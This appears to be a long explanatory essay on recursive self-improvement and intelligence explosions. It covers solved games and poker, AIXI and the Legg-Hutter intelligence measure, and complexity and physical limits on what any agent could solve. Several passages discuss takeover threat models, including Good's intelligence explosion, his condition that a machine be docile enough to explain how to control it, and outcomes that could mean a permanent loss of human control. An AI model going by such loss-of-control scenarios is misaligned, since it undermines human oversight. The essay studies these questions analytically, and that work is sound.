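# Recursive self-improvement, solved decision problems, and whether truly general AI would end well or badly

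## What do "solved decision problem" and "recursive self-improvement" mean?

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a loop in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which are in turn better at building AI systems. Mathematicians were discussing such loops in the middle of the twentieth century. The Oxford researcher Ord (2026) notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that leading AI companies increasingly talk about having an AI system design and build its own successor.

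One line of thought holds that a system able to improve its own problem-solving without limit would eventually run out of open problems, much as a perfect tic-tac-toe player has nothing left to learn about the game. It would know the best action in every situation. The effect on people would then depend on the system's goals, and the outcomes under discussion range from great benefit to a permanent loss of human control. The word "solved" comes from the study of decisions and games, where it has several exact meanings that are easy to confuse.

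### Decision problems

Here, a decision problem is a situation described by its possible states, the actions open to an agent in each state, the results of each action (often given only as probabilities), and a goal that assigns a value to those results. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every situation the agent may meet. A policy is best if no other policy has a higher expected value. In computability theory, "decision problem" instead means a class of yes-or-no questions, such as "is this whole number prime?", and the issue is whether a single procedure can answer them all.

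For example, suppose an agent gains 10 if it succeeds at a task and nothing if it fails. It can attempt the task at once, with a 0.6 probability of success, or prepare first, which subtracts 1 from its payoff but raises the probability to 0.9. We can find the best policy by working backwards. Once the agent has prepared, only the attempt is left, and that is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. At the start, attempting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, while preparing is worth 9 − 1 = 8. The best policy is therefore to prepare and then attempt. The problem is solved exactly because the agent knows a best policy and can carry it out.

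The same procedure works for any problem with finitely many states and a definite end. Textbooks write it as the Bellman equation:

V(s) = max over actions a of [ r(s, a) + Σ p(s′ | s, a) · V(s′) ]

Here V(s) is the value of being in state s, r(s, a) is the immediate gain or cost of action a, and p(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the action leads to state s′. The goal determines the values of the last states, and applying the equation to earlier and earlier states gives the rest. In practice, the number of states makes this difficult.

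Even in this toy problem, a solution doesn't guarantee success, since the agent with the best policy still fails one time in ten. The best policy also depends on how much the agent values success. If success is worth only 2, with everything else unchanged, the direct attempt is worth 1.2 and preparing first is worth 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8, so the direct attempt becomes the best policy. Preparing is better only if success is worth more than about 3.3.

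### Solved games

Games gave the field its vocabulary because their rules fix in advance the possible states, the legal moves and how the winner is decided. *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2015) sets out three grades of solution distinguished by the computer scientist Victor Allis. An *ultra-weak* solution gives only the result of perfect play from the starting position. The board game Hex is the standard example, because a short proof shows that the first player can always win, but nobody knows how on large boards. A *weak* solution adds a strategy that secures the result from the starting position, using reasonable computing resources. A *strong* solution gives such a strategy for every legal position, including positions that only a blunder could produce.

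Epstein (2022) notes in *Playing for More than the Win* that a strong solution to tic-tac-toe is trivial because the game has so few positions. Checkers has about 5 × 10²⁰ positions. Jonathan Schaeffer's team began work on it in 1989 and in 2007 announced a proof that perfect play by both sides ends in a draw. Their solution is weak, which Epstein says is what people usually mean when they announce that they have "solved" a game.

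An AI system that knew the best action in *every* situation would have a strong solution of the world. In practice, it could manage with a weak solution whose starting position was the state of the world when the system began to act. Even a weak solution would be enormously demanding, because it has to include a reply to anything the other side might do.

Beating people at a game is much easier than solving it. Schaeffer's earlier program Chinook took a world championship title from human players long before the proof was complete, and programs now outplay every human at chess and Go, although nobody has solved either game. Bowling and colleagues distinguish the two achievements because a champion program only has to play better than its opponents, while a solution cannot lose to any opponent in a fair game.

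### What "effectively solved" means: the case of poker

Many problems are too large or too dependent on chance to solve exactly, so it is more useful to ask how close a known policy comes to the best one. The clearest answer on record is for heads-up limit hold'em, a two-player form of Texas hold'em poker with fixed bet sizes and a cap on the number of raises. It has 3.16 × 10¹⁷ possible states, fewer than checkers, but players cannot see each other's cards. They therefore cannot tell apart states that differ only in the opponent's hand, which leaves 3.19 × 10¹⁴ distinguishable decision points.

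The simple method of working backwards doesn't work in poker because players can't see each other's cards. Whether you should call a bet depends on how often your opponent bluffs, and how often your opponent should bluff depends on how often you call. A poker strategy therefore assigns probabilities to the actions at each decision point. The goal is to find a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies such that neither player can gain by changing only their own. If one player's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy secures at least the value of the game, on average, against any opponent.

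Bowling and colleagues approximated one by having an algorithm play against itself. At every decision point, the algorithm kept a running total of each action's "regret", roughly how much more that action would have earned than the play chosen, and shifted probability towards actions with positive regret. A cluster of 200 machines went through the whole game 1,579 times in 68.5 days.

The resulting strategy is not perfect. It would lose an average of 0.986 thousandths of a big blind (the unit of stakes) per game to an opponent who exploits its every weakness.

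The paper's test for whether the flaw is small enough to ignore is based on a person who plays this ideal counter-strategy without error for 200 games an hour, 12 hours a day, every day for 70 years, or about 61 million games. Because of luck, the result of one game has a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds, and the lifetime total has a standard deviation of 5 × √61,000,000, or about 39,000. The player's expected lifetime profit from the flaw is about 60,000 big blinds. That is only about 1.5 standard deviations, so roughly one such player in sixteen would still end up with a loss. The usual statistical standard requires 1.64 standard deviations, which allows one chance in 20 of error, so a lifetime of play could not distinguish the strategy from an exact solution. That standard puts the cut-off at 0.00105 big blinds per game. The paper rounds this to one thousandth and calls the game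 "essentially weakly solved" because the strategy's flaw is just below it.

Going by this case, a problem can be called "effectively solved" when somebody knows a policy that falls short of the best by too little to matter, and can state the test used to judge that. The test is a matter of choice, and if it had pooled the results of four lifetimes instead of one, the cut-off would have halved and the strategy would have failed. A lifetime of repetition also makes sense only for decisions that recur often at modest stakes. People would have to set the tolerance in some other way for a choice that comes once and cannot be undone. Computing the figure of 0.986 required the complete rules of the game, which specify every consequence of every action, and no one has such rules for the world at large.

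The poker computation also showed that the dealer has an advantage of between 87.7 and 89.7 thousandths of a big blind per game. Against a dealer who plays perfectly, the player in the other seat loses that much on average, even if they know and follow the best policy.

### Good's argument and the meaning of RSI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system about as capable as a human across most cognitive tasks. A superintelligence is far more capable than humans across virtually all of them. This is close to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's usage, as Brundage (2015) summarises it in a review of Bostrom's book on the subject. Both terms are defined relative to humans, so a superintelligence could still fall far short of the best possible policy in most of what it did.

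The idea that machines might improve through their own work is old. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) traces part of it to John von Neumann, who began studying machines that build other machines in the late 1940s. He conjectured that machines below a critical size could build only machines simpler than themselves, while those above it could build more complex ones. According to the timeline in Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), Alan Turing expected in 1951 that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and at some stage take control, and the statistician I. J. Good described using a machine to design a better one as early as 1959.

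Good gave the full statement in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966), which most later writers date to 1965. The paper defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines than people can. Since it would itself be the best machine people had designed, it could design one better than itself. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

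The first round of this reasoning is hard to fault if one accepts the definition and assumes that designing machines takes only thought, with no factories or slow experiments to slow it down. The later rounds also require each new machine to build one that is better than itself at designing machines, a repetition that Ord observes Good left implicit. The philosopher Chalmers makes it central to his account in *The Singularity*, where every generation of machines builds a cleverer one. Even then, the gains might shrink. Improvements of 1, then ½, then ¼, and so on can continue forever without their total reaching 2, so endless improvement is compatible with a ceiling on capability. Whether the gains would shrink in this way is a question for growth models.

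Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". A Gizmodo article complains that people who quote the passage nearly always omit this condition. The complaint has some force, since the quotations in Ord and in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) both stop before it, though *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent* (Connolly, Althaus and Skipper) includes it. The condition is odd because Good hoped the machine itself would explain how to control it, rather than requiring people to know how before they switch it on. This presupposes that the machine is already cooperative enough to answer honestly. Good also supported building such a machine, and his paper opens with the statement that human survival depends on doing so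 early.

Writers since Good have used "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) both broadly and narrowly. Ord uses the broad sense, which includes cases where humans still do almost all the work, where a system builds a wholly new system instead of editing its own files, or where the gains soon stop. Zhang and colleagues prefer a narrow sense, in which a system must improve its *capacity to improve*. They draw on a classification by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Its lowest level is mere self-modification, as when a computer virus rewrites its own code to escape detection. "Weak" RSI gets better results from a fixed method of improvement, with diminishing returns. "Strong" RSI improves the method itself, which makes the next round of improvement more effective. They consider virtually all current self-improving systems weak.

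Salvaggio, a critic of the idea, reasonably asks what "self" refers to in "recursive self-improvement". If an AI model writes code for its successor while human staff choose the research goals and decide which results count as progress, then the self-improving system is the company, including its AI model. This counts as RSI under the broad definition at the head of this section, even though the model might not be able to keep the loop going alone.

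An intelligence explosion is very rapid growth in AI capability driven by RSI. RSI can occur without an explosion, and under the broad definition it often would.

### The claim in six steps

No single work appears to make the whole argument that self-improvement leads to solved problems and then to a good or bad outcome. The version below combines steps from game theorists with steps from Good's argument.

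1. Any situation that an agent may face can take the form of a decision problem.
2. Every such problem has a best policy.
3. A system that keeps improving itself can come closer and closer to that policy.
4. In time the remaining gap becomes too small to matter, and the system's environment is effectively solved.
5. From then on the system's objective, meaning what its behaviour in fact aims at, fixes the outcome.
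6. That outcome is either benign or catastrophic for people.

The first step has respectable support. Bowling and colleagues point out that the formal model behind the poker result also covers auctions, negotiation and security, and von Neumann intended his theory of games more for real life, with its bluffing and guesswork, than for chess. But even if any situation could be modelled this way, it doesn't follow that anyone has written down the model, with all the states listed and all the probabilities right.

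Several theorems cover the second step, each under its own conditions. *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017, extended version) credits Ernst Zermelo with proving in 1913 that finite two-player games are solvable when there is no hidden information and one side's gain is the other's loss. Von Neumann proved a more general theorem in 1928. For an agent that does not know the rules of its world in advance, the usual reference point is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal agent, which no computer can run.

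Good's loop belongs to step 3, but it doesn't establish all that the step requires. Each machine in the series is better than the one before, but the argument doesn't show that the series approaches the best policy rather than levelling off below it. Step 4 then needs a test of what counts as "too small to matter". The poker researchers could construct such a test because they had the rules.

In the toy problem, the best policy flipped when success was worth 2 instead of 10. Step 5 relies on the same principle, that once ability is no longer in short supply, the goal determines what the agent does. But the goal determines the outcome only if the agent is also in a strong enough position to bring it about. In the poker example, the player in the second seat loses to a perfect dealer despite playing perfectly. Similarly, a system in an effectively solved environment would still be limited by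 chance, its starting resources and the actions of other capable agents.

The last step leaves no room for anything between the two extremes, and it is where Good's condition about docility belongs.

Good himself concluded only that machines would far surpass people, which does not require steps 2 and 4. The program Polaris won a match against professional players of heads-up limit hold'em years before anyone had solved the game. An objection to the idea of a solved world therefore does not refute people's hopes or fears about superintelligence, which require only that machines be much better than we are.

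## Is there a best possible agent?

For an agent that knows the rules of its world, there is a best policy, meaning one at least as good as every other, under mild conditions. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) lists them: finitely many actions and observations, rewards between 0 and 1, and enough discounting of the distant future to keep the total reward finite.

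That result covers each world separately. But a general agent starts without knowing which world it is in, and the best policy for one world can be terrible in another. So "best" has to mean best across many possible worlds, and somebody has to decide how much weight to give each one.

### The Legg-Hutter measure

In 2007 the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter turned an informal idea, that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, into a formula:

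Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) · V(π, ν), summed over all computable environments ν

Υ (upsilon) is the intelligence score of the policy π (pi). Each ν (nu) is an environment, a set of rules that a computer program could simulate, including a rule that assigns a numerical reward at every step. V(π, ν) is the policy's expected total reward in that environment, with later rewards discounted and the result scaled to lie between 0 and 1. K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so the factor 2^(−K(ν)) halves with every extra bit. Σ (sigma) means that the results for all the environments are added together.

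The score is expected performance over every computable world, with simpler worlds counting for more. A world with a 10-bit description has a weight of about one thousandth, and one with a 20-bit description has a weight of about one millionth. Some weighting is necessary because there are infinitely many worlds and the total has to stay finite. Favoring simple worlds is a version of Ockham's razor.

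The environment includes the reward rule, which sets the agent's goal, so the measure averages over goals as well as over laws of nature. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), uses the measure informally to place human-level AI and superintelligence on a single scale. AIXI is at the top of that scale.

### How AIXI chooses

AIXI starts with every program that could be generating its world. After each step it discards the programs whose output doesn't match what it has seen, and it weights each remaining program by 2 to the power of minus its length. It scales these weights to add up to 1 and uses them as probabilities. It then picks the action with the highest expected reward.

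Suppose that only two programs still fit the history, one 10 bits long and the other 12. The shorter one has four times the weight, so the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. Action A would earn 0.5 if the shorter program is right and 1 if the longer one is. Action B would earn 0.7 if the shorter program is right and 0 if the longer one is. The expected reward is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6 for A and 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.56 for B, so AIXI chooses A, even though B is better under the more likely program.

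With more than one step to go, AIXI works backwards through all possible futures, taking the best action at its own turns and the average at the world's turns, much as the Bellman equation does. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, fits the whole agent into one line:

aₖ = arg max over aₖ Σ … max over aₘ Σ [ rₖ + … + rₘ ] · Σ 2^(−ℓ(q))

Here aₖ is the action at the current step k, m is the agent's last step, and rₖ to rₘ are the rewards still to come. The last sum runs over every program q, of length ℓ(q), that outputs exactly the observations and rewards in question when given the agent's actions. The other sums average over the observations and rewards that might come next.

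This formula doesn't need a separate term for curiosity, because an experiment that is likely to bring more reward later already has a higher expected reward.

AIXI has the highest Legg-Hutter score of any agent almost by construction, because the score and the agent use the same weights. Genewein and colleagues explain that no other agent gets more reward on average under those weights, though others can get more in some environments. The poker strategy in the last section has a much stronger guarantee, because it keeps its losses within a known limit against every opponent.

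Nobody can run AIXI, because no program computes it. Hutter called it "limit-computable", meaning that a program could print a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right action, but nobody could tell when it had settled. Wyeth and Hutter warn that exact AIXI may be even harder to compute than that in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Rough approximations exist, and one learned tic-tac-toe, Pac-Man and a miniature form of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules.

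### Hutter's argument that intelligence has an upper bound

If there is a highest possible intelligence score, intelligence can't grow forever. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, considers whether this rules out an intelligence explosion, starting with a world containing only games of tic-tac-toe. A simple program can learn to play perfectly there, and no agent can then behave more intelligently, however fast its computer becomes.

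In a world of chess, a best strategy also exists, which is to search every line of play to the end of the game. No practical computer could finish the search, so programs can only get closer to perfect play. Hutter lets I stand for the strength of the best program so far, with 1 for perfect play, and supposes that I rises steadily and reaches 1 at some date. Strength does not explode on this scale. But if we report 1/(1 − I) instead, the same programs playing the same games score 10, 100 and 1,000 rather than 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999, and the figure goes to infinity as the date approaches.

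Hutter thinks the original scale is more plausible, since a program at 0.999 is only slightly better than one at 0.998. That is less clear if I is the chance of getting a decision right. Then 1/(1 − I) is the average number of decisions up to and including the first mistake, and it rises from 100 to 1,000 as I goes from 0.99 to 0.999. For someone who wants a machine to carry out a task of 500 steps, the rescaled figure may be more useful.

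Hutter is careful about what the bound implies. He writes that in a society of agents all close to AIXI, a tiny advantage might still decide who survives or holds power, as split seconds decide a race. The formula is another reason for caution, because it gives complex worlds very little weight. A world whose shortest description takes 1,000 bits contributes at most 2^(−1000), or about 10^(−301), to the score. An agent could do worse in that world alone without visibly changing its score, even though it could be the world we live in.

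Leike and Hutter prove that a policy can come as close to the maximum score as one likes by copying AIXI's first k actions from a table and then repeating one arbitrary action forever, provided that k is large enough. This works because rewards in the distant future count for very little. The policy exists even though nobody could compile the table. A near-perfect score is therefore a poor test of whether an agent has effectively solved its environment.

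We also can't tell from the bound how far below it humans are. Hutter doubts that people are already close to it, but says he can't rule this out. An intelligence explosion that began far below the bound and ended just under it would look the same to us as one without any bound.

### The choice of prior

The weights 2^(−K(ν)) depend on the programming language we use to measure program length. A world that takes 50 bits to describe in one language might take 500 in another. Theorists call the resulting starting probabilities a prior.

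The choice of language hardly matters for pure prediction. Any general-purpose language can run programs from any other using a translator of fixed length, so changing the language adds at most a fixed number of wrong predictions. Leike and Hutter showed that AIXI has no such guarantee, though many researchers had expected a similar one.

The main construction is a "dogmatic" prior, which can be built around any computable policy, even doing nothing. It favors a world that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but gives zero reward forever after a single departure. A suitable choice of language gives this world about 99% of the initial probability and leaves 1% for everything else. Departing from the policy can then be worth at most about 0.01, because it earns no reward in the punishing world. So AIXI follows the policy as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so.

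Experience doesn't help, because the punishing world and the ordinary ones look identical until the agent disobeys. It never does, so the probabilities stay where they started. In an example from Leike and Hutter, an agent earns a point each time it correctly guesses the next bit in a sequence. If its dogma is a policy that gets only every third bit right, AIXI will stick with that policy and score worse than someone guessing by coin toss.

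AIXI with one prior can score arbitrarily close to the minimum when we measure it with another, a result called "Some AIXIs are Stupid". Conversely, for any computable policy, including doing nothing, some prior gives it almost the highest possible score. Another proposed standard, Pareto optimality, requires only that no other policy do at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Every policy provably meets it. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) also finds that AIXItl, a version of AIXI with limits on program length and running time, never acts at all under a "Gödel prior".

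Leike and Hutter acknowledge that these priors are contrived. Their theorems show that the mathematics doesn't determine which priors are sensible, not that AIXI would fail with a sensible one. Requiring that programs translate between the chosen language and a standard one with few extra bits wouldn't fully solve this problem, because the dogmatic language in the example needs at most seven extra bits to run an ordinary program, and somebody would still have to choose the standard. As a practical remedy, Genewein and colleagues suggest training a predictor on as much relevant data as possible. That should help in situations the data cover, but no data record the results of actions that nobody has ever taken.

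### Traps

Suppose an agent is in a corridor with two doors that lock behind anyone who goes through. One leads to a reward of 1 at every step forever, and the other to a reward of 0 forever. The agent has no evidence about which is which, so each door has an expected reward of 0.5 per step. Even the best available policy therefore has a 50% chance of the worst possible result, a reward of 0 forever.

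If the agent could come back out, it would try one door and switch if it had chosen badly. Over 100 steps it would earn 99.5 on average, compared with 50 when the doors lock. The lock is also why the prior matters. One language might make the left door look four times as likely to be the good one, and another might favour the right door just as strongly. A misleading prior would lose the agent only one step's reward if the doors were unlocked, but when they lock it loses all the reward, because the agent learns of its mistake too late to correct it.

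Suppose the agent can also stay in the corridor for a reward of 0.6 at every step. If AIXI gives each door even odds of being the good one, it stays there forever, because 0.6 is more than the 0.5 it expects from going through a door. It therefore never learns which door is good. Its designers could force it to explore by having it occasionally act at random, but it would eventually go through one of the doors and average 0.5 from then on.

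An agent meets a standard called weak asymptotic optimality if its policy comes to do as well, on average over time, as the best policy *from the situation it is then in*. The agent behind the bad door meets this standard because nothing it could do there would earn more, while the agent in the corridor fails because it could still get a reward of 1. Leike and Hutter make the general objection that an agent can meet the standard by walking into a trap. AIXI doesn't meet it. An agent called BayesExp does, but only by taking exploratory actions that it rates as very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. No agent can meet the stronger version, which drops the averaging over time.

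Agents can do much better in worlds where every mistake can be undone. In a broad class of these worlds, an agent that updates its probabilities as AIXI does will approach the best policy if it is sufficiently far-sighted.

### An agent inside its own world

AIXI is also separate from the world it acts on. Wyeth and Hutter compare it to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't expect anything in the game to rewrite their brain. A real AI system runs on a computer that is part of its world, where people and other programs can damage, copy or alter it.

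AIXI considers only computable worlds, and AIXI is not computable, so no world on its list contains AIXI. It therefore can't correctly represent itself or another AIXI it interacts with. Adding the missing agents to the list doesn't solve the problem. If we add agent 2's policy to the list that agent 1 considers, agent 1's best policy may change, which may change agent 2's best policy to one that is not on the list.

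One known solution uses a "reflective oracle", a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that may themselves consult the device. With the oracle, agents of this kind can appear on one another's lists. Wyeth and Hutter favour this approach, partly because a program could approximate such an oracle ever more closely. They also tried a more direct approach, a version of AIXI that predicts its own actions along with everything else. If an adversary picks the actions, this version can fail to learn even a world that only repeats each action back to it. It is not known whether it would also fail when it picks its own actions. A small correction to its probabilities lets it learn any world without randomness.

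Another variant, Self-AIXI, models its own future behaviour and looks only one step ahead instead of searching through every possible future. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) constructs it with reflective oracles. According to *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026), the original attempt to prove that Self-AIXI comes to act optimally relied on unjustified assumptions. The paper fixes this by adding a small chance of a random action at each step, which allows a proof that the agent eventually comes close to optimal. In the corridor, however, those random actions would take the agent through a locked door.

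*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that assigns probabilities to whole universes that include the agent itself. This changes which action counts as best. Suppose two copies of one AI system each choose whether to cooperate, without communicating. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Under standard game theory, each should defect, because defecting scores higher whatever the other copy does. But an agent that treats its own choice as evidence about its copy's choice expects the two to match, so it cooperates to get 3 points rather than 1. Philosophers have argued for decades over which choice is rational, and the mathematics of self-prediction doesn't settle the dispute.

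None of this work yet covers an agent that rewrites itself. In 2012 Hutter guessed that approximations of AIXI would probably improve themselves, since that would bring more reward. In 2025 Wyeth and Hutter wrote that it is an open question how even the reflective version would treat recursive self-improvement. The question is difficult because these ideal agents have unlimited computing time, so they would gain nothing from a faster or more efficient successor.

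### Which sense of "best" survives

Step 2 of the claim is true of a fully specified problem. But if an agent doesn't know its world, the specification has to include a prior, and if that world contains copies of the agent, it also has to include an assumption about what the agent's choice reveals about the copies' choices. Nobody has found an agent that is best under every prior and every such assumption, and the results on priors and traps suggest that none exists.

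This matters for step 3, in which a self-improving system approaches the best policy. When mistakes do little harm and can be reversed, as in chess or testing a program on a spare machine, experience can correct a poor prior, and systems that started with different priors could end up with much the same policy. When a choice is irreversible, two systems could reason flawlessly from different priors and choose differently. More intelligence of the kind AIXI represents would not make them agree before they chose.

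## What would stay unsolved however capable the system?

Step 4 of the claim is that the gap between a self-improving system's policy and the best one eventually becomes too small to matter. Mathematics and physics set some limits that apply to any system. Some would stop the system from finding the best policy. Others would mean that even the best policy achieves little, because the system can't foresee what will happen or because its opponents are as capable as it is.

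### Chess, Go and planning

Complexity theorists study how hard chess is in general by imagining it on an n × n board with more pieces and asking how the time needed for perfect play grows with n. In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that it grows exponentially. J. M. Robson proved the same for Go in 1983 and for checkers in 1984. If each extra row doubles the time, 100 extra rows multiply it by about 10³⁰.

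These theorems don't depend on any unproved conjecture, at least for conventional computers. In 1965, Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved that some computations in a very large class have no fast method, meaning one that runs in polynomial time, where the number of steps stays below a fixed power of the problem's size. Fraenkel and Lichtenstein later showed how to encode any computation from that class in a chess position, so a fast method for chess would be a fast method for the whole class.

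The chess proof, however, requires rules that let games last for exponentially many moves. If some version of the fifty-move rule ended every game within, say, n³ moves, the problem would be in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Nearly all theorists believe that the hardest problems in PSPACE have no fast method, but nobody has proved it.

Planning with incomplete information has the same uncertain status. One example is a robot with unreliable sensors that must cross a building in a limited number of steps. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that finding the best policy for such problems is PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem in PSPACE.

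The problem gets worse when plans have no time limit. Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved in 1999 that no program can then always tell whether any plan has a chance of success above a given figure. The reason is clearest for an agent that observes nothing and must fix its whole list of actions in advance. One can design a world that checks, with a small chance of error, whether the list spells out the complete run of some computer program. A good plan then exists only if that program eventually stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can settle whether programs stop. The 1999 result is also unconditional, and faster hardware would not change it.

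An agent that tolerates a small error can replace the undecidable question of whether a plan beats an exact threshold with a finite calculation, though possibly a very long one. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and each step counts for 1% less than the one before. The whole future is then worth at most 100, and everything after step 460 is worth less than 1. An agent that plans for 460 steps and ignores the rest therefore loses less than 1% of the maximum.

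All these theorems also concern the hardest cases, and the cases that people care about may be easier. The travelling salesman problem asks for the shortest round trip through a set of places, and no known method is fast on every map. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* (2026) describes a tour of 24,978 places in Sweden, 855,597 units long, that Keld Helsgaun found in March 2003. By June, researchers had proved that no tour could be shorter than 855,528 units, so Helsgaun's was within 0.01% of the best, which is close enough for anyone driving the route. They needed until May 2004, and the equivalent of 85 years on one processor, to prove that it was the best.

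### Proofs that AI laboratories claimed in 2026

Most other results about hard problems depend on the conjecture that P ≠ NP. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve quickly, and NP is the class in which a correct "yes" comes with evidence that a computer can check quickly. "Is there a tour shorter than a given length?" is in NP, because anyone can add up the length of a proposed tour. If P equalled NP, finding an answer would never be much harder than checking one. The question was still open in early December 2026. Even if P equalled NP, chess on an n × n board would still take exponential time.

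The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), a stronger conjecture than P ≠ NP, is probably false. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of setting n true-or-false variables to satisfy a list of conditions with three variables each. Trying every setting takes 2ⁿ steps. According to ETH, every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed number c above zero. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each published an AI-written proof of a method that needs fewer steps than this, whatever the value of c, once n is large enough. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog of theorists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch, gives OpenAI's exponent as an unspecified constant times n · log log n / √(log n).

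This advance is smaller than it sounds. If the constant is 1 and the logarithms are to base 2, the exponent for a million variables falls from 1,000,000 to about 970,000. Older methods solve 3-SAT in about 1.31ⁿ steps, and on the same assumptions the new method would be faster only when n exceeds 2⁵⁰⁰. The refutation removes a reason to think many problems are extremely hard, but it doesn't make any of them easy.

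OpenAI published its paper with a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step. Two researchers soon wrote simpler versions, and the blog post said it was safe to assume that the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) was "toast", though its author had not verified the proof. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who proposed ETH, are helping to organise an independent review with Ryan Williams, who has long doubted it. In The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), Impagliazzo says he would have preferred a human discoverer who could explain the thinking behind the proof. *Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict* (2026) reports that the review was still under way on 7 November, and Genewein and colleagues call the results "candidate refutations".

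Several other claims from the autumn point towards firmer limits instead. One is a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, released by OpenAI on 6 October, which bears on how good approximate answers can be. For example, one problem is to divide the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. A fast method from the 1990s always achieves at least 87.8% of the best possible number. If the conjecture is true and P ≠ NP, no fast method can guarantee a higher percentage on every network, so for some problems even "effectively solved" may be out of reach in the worst case. The complexity theorist Aaronson (2026) wrote the day after the proof's release that it had a Lean certificate but that apparently no human had understood it yet.

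On 23 November, OpenAI and Anthropic both released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP that Leslie Valiant proposed in 1979. The result implies that computing the permanent, a function of a table of numbers, takes more than polynomially many additions and multiplications. Three independently written checkers accepted Anthropic's proof, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026), but RBC-Ukraine's *Прорив після 47 років пошуків* reports that Anthropic admitted no human mathematician had yet checked it. A checker confirms that the conclusion follows from the formal definitions, but people still have to confirm that those definitions express the original problem.

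Aaronson (2026), *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, puts the probability of P ≠ NP at 95% after the refutation of ETH, down from 97%, and at 96% after VP ≠ VNP. Aaronson (2026), *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, published a day later, says a proof of P ≠ NP "is not far". It responds to two more claims from OpenAI, one of which is that the best way to multiply two n × n tables of numbers takes about n^2.25 steps. AI models spend much of their computing time on this operation. If the proof of this bound holds, a self-improving system could reach that rate of growth but never beat it, however many successors it designed.

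*Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reported that laboratories might be withholding other results that could affect encryption. Aaronson believes such results exist but doesn't know what they are. Quantum computers are also unlikely to remove these limits. *Důkaz významné matematické domněnky o kvantových počítačích nalezen s pomocí AI* (Root.cz, 2026) describes a claimed proof, not yet peer-reviewed, that quantum computers gain no exponential advantage on problems without special structure, at least when one counts how often they must read the input.

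### Counting positions against the laws of physics

Theorems about n × n boards don't settle how hard ordinary chess is, but we can ask whether any physical machine could examine every legal position. John Tromp estimates that there are about 4.8 × 10⁴⁴ of them. A machine that examined a trillion a second would need about 1.5 × 10²⁵ years.

In *Ultimate Physical Limits to Computation* (2000), the physicist Seth Lloyd worked out how far machines could improve. Quantum mechanics limits a system with energy E to 2E/(πħ) operations per second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. One kilogram of matter, converted entirely to energy, has about 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, so its limit is 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. Lloyd also calculated that a kilogram of matter in one litre could store about 2.1 × 10³¹ bits.

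With one operation per position, this computer would get through chess in about a microsecond:

4.8 × 10⁴⁴ ÷ 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ ≈ 9 × 10⁻⁷ seconds

Storing the answers is harder. Recording each position as a win, draw or loss takes about 1.6 bits, or 7.7 × 10⁴⁴ bits for all positions. That would fill about 3.7 × 10¹³ of Lloyd's one-kilogram computers, which together would weigh as much as an asteroid about three kilometres across. Nobody knows how to build such a computer, which would run at hundreds of millions of degrees, but physics doesn't rule out a complete solution of chess.

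Epstein puts the number of states in Go at about 3³⁶¹, or 1.7 × 10¹⁷², since each of the 361 points can be empty, black or white. Tromp found in 2016 that about 1.2% of these arrangements are legal, or 2.1 × 10¹⁷⁰. Lloyd's *Computational Capacity of the Universe* (2002) estimates that everything in the observable universe could have performed at most about 10¹²⁰ operations since the Big Bang. Going through every legal Go position, at one operation each, would take about 2 × 10⁵⁰ times as many operations.

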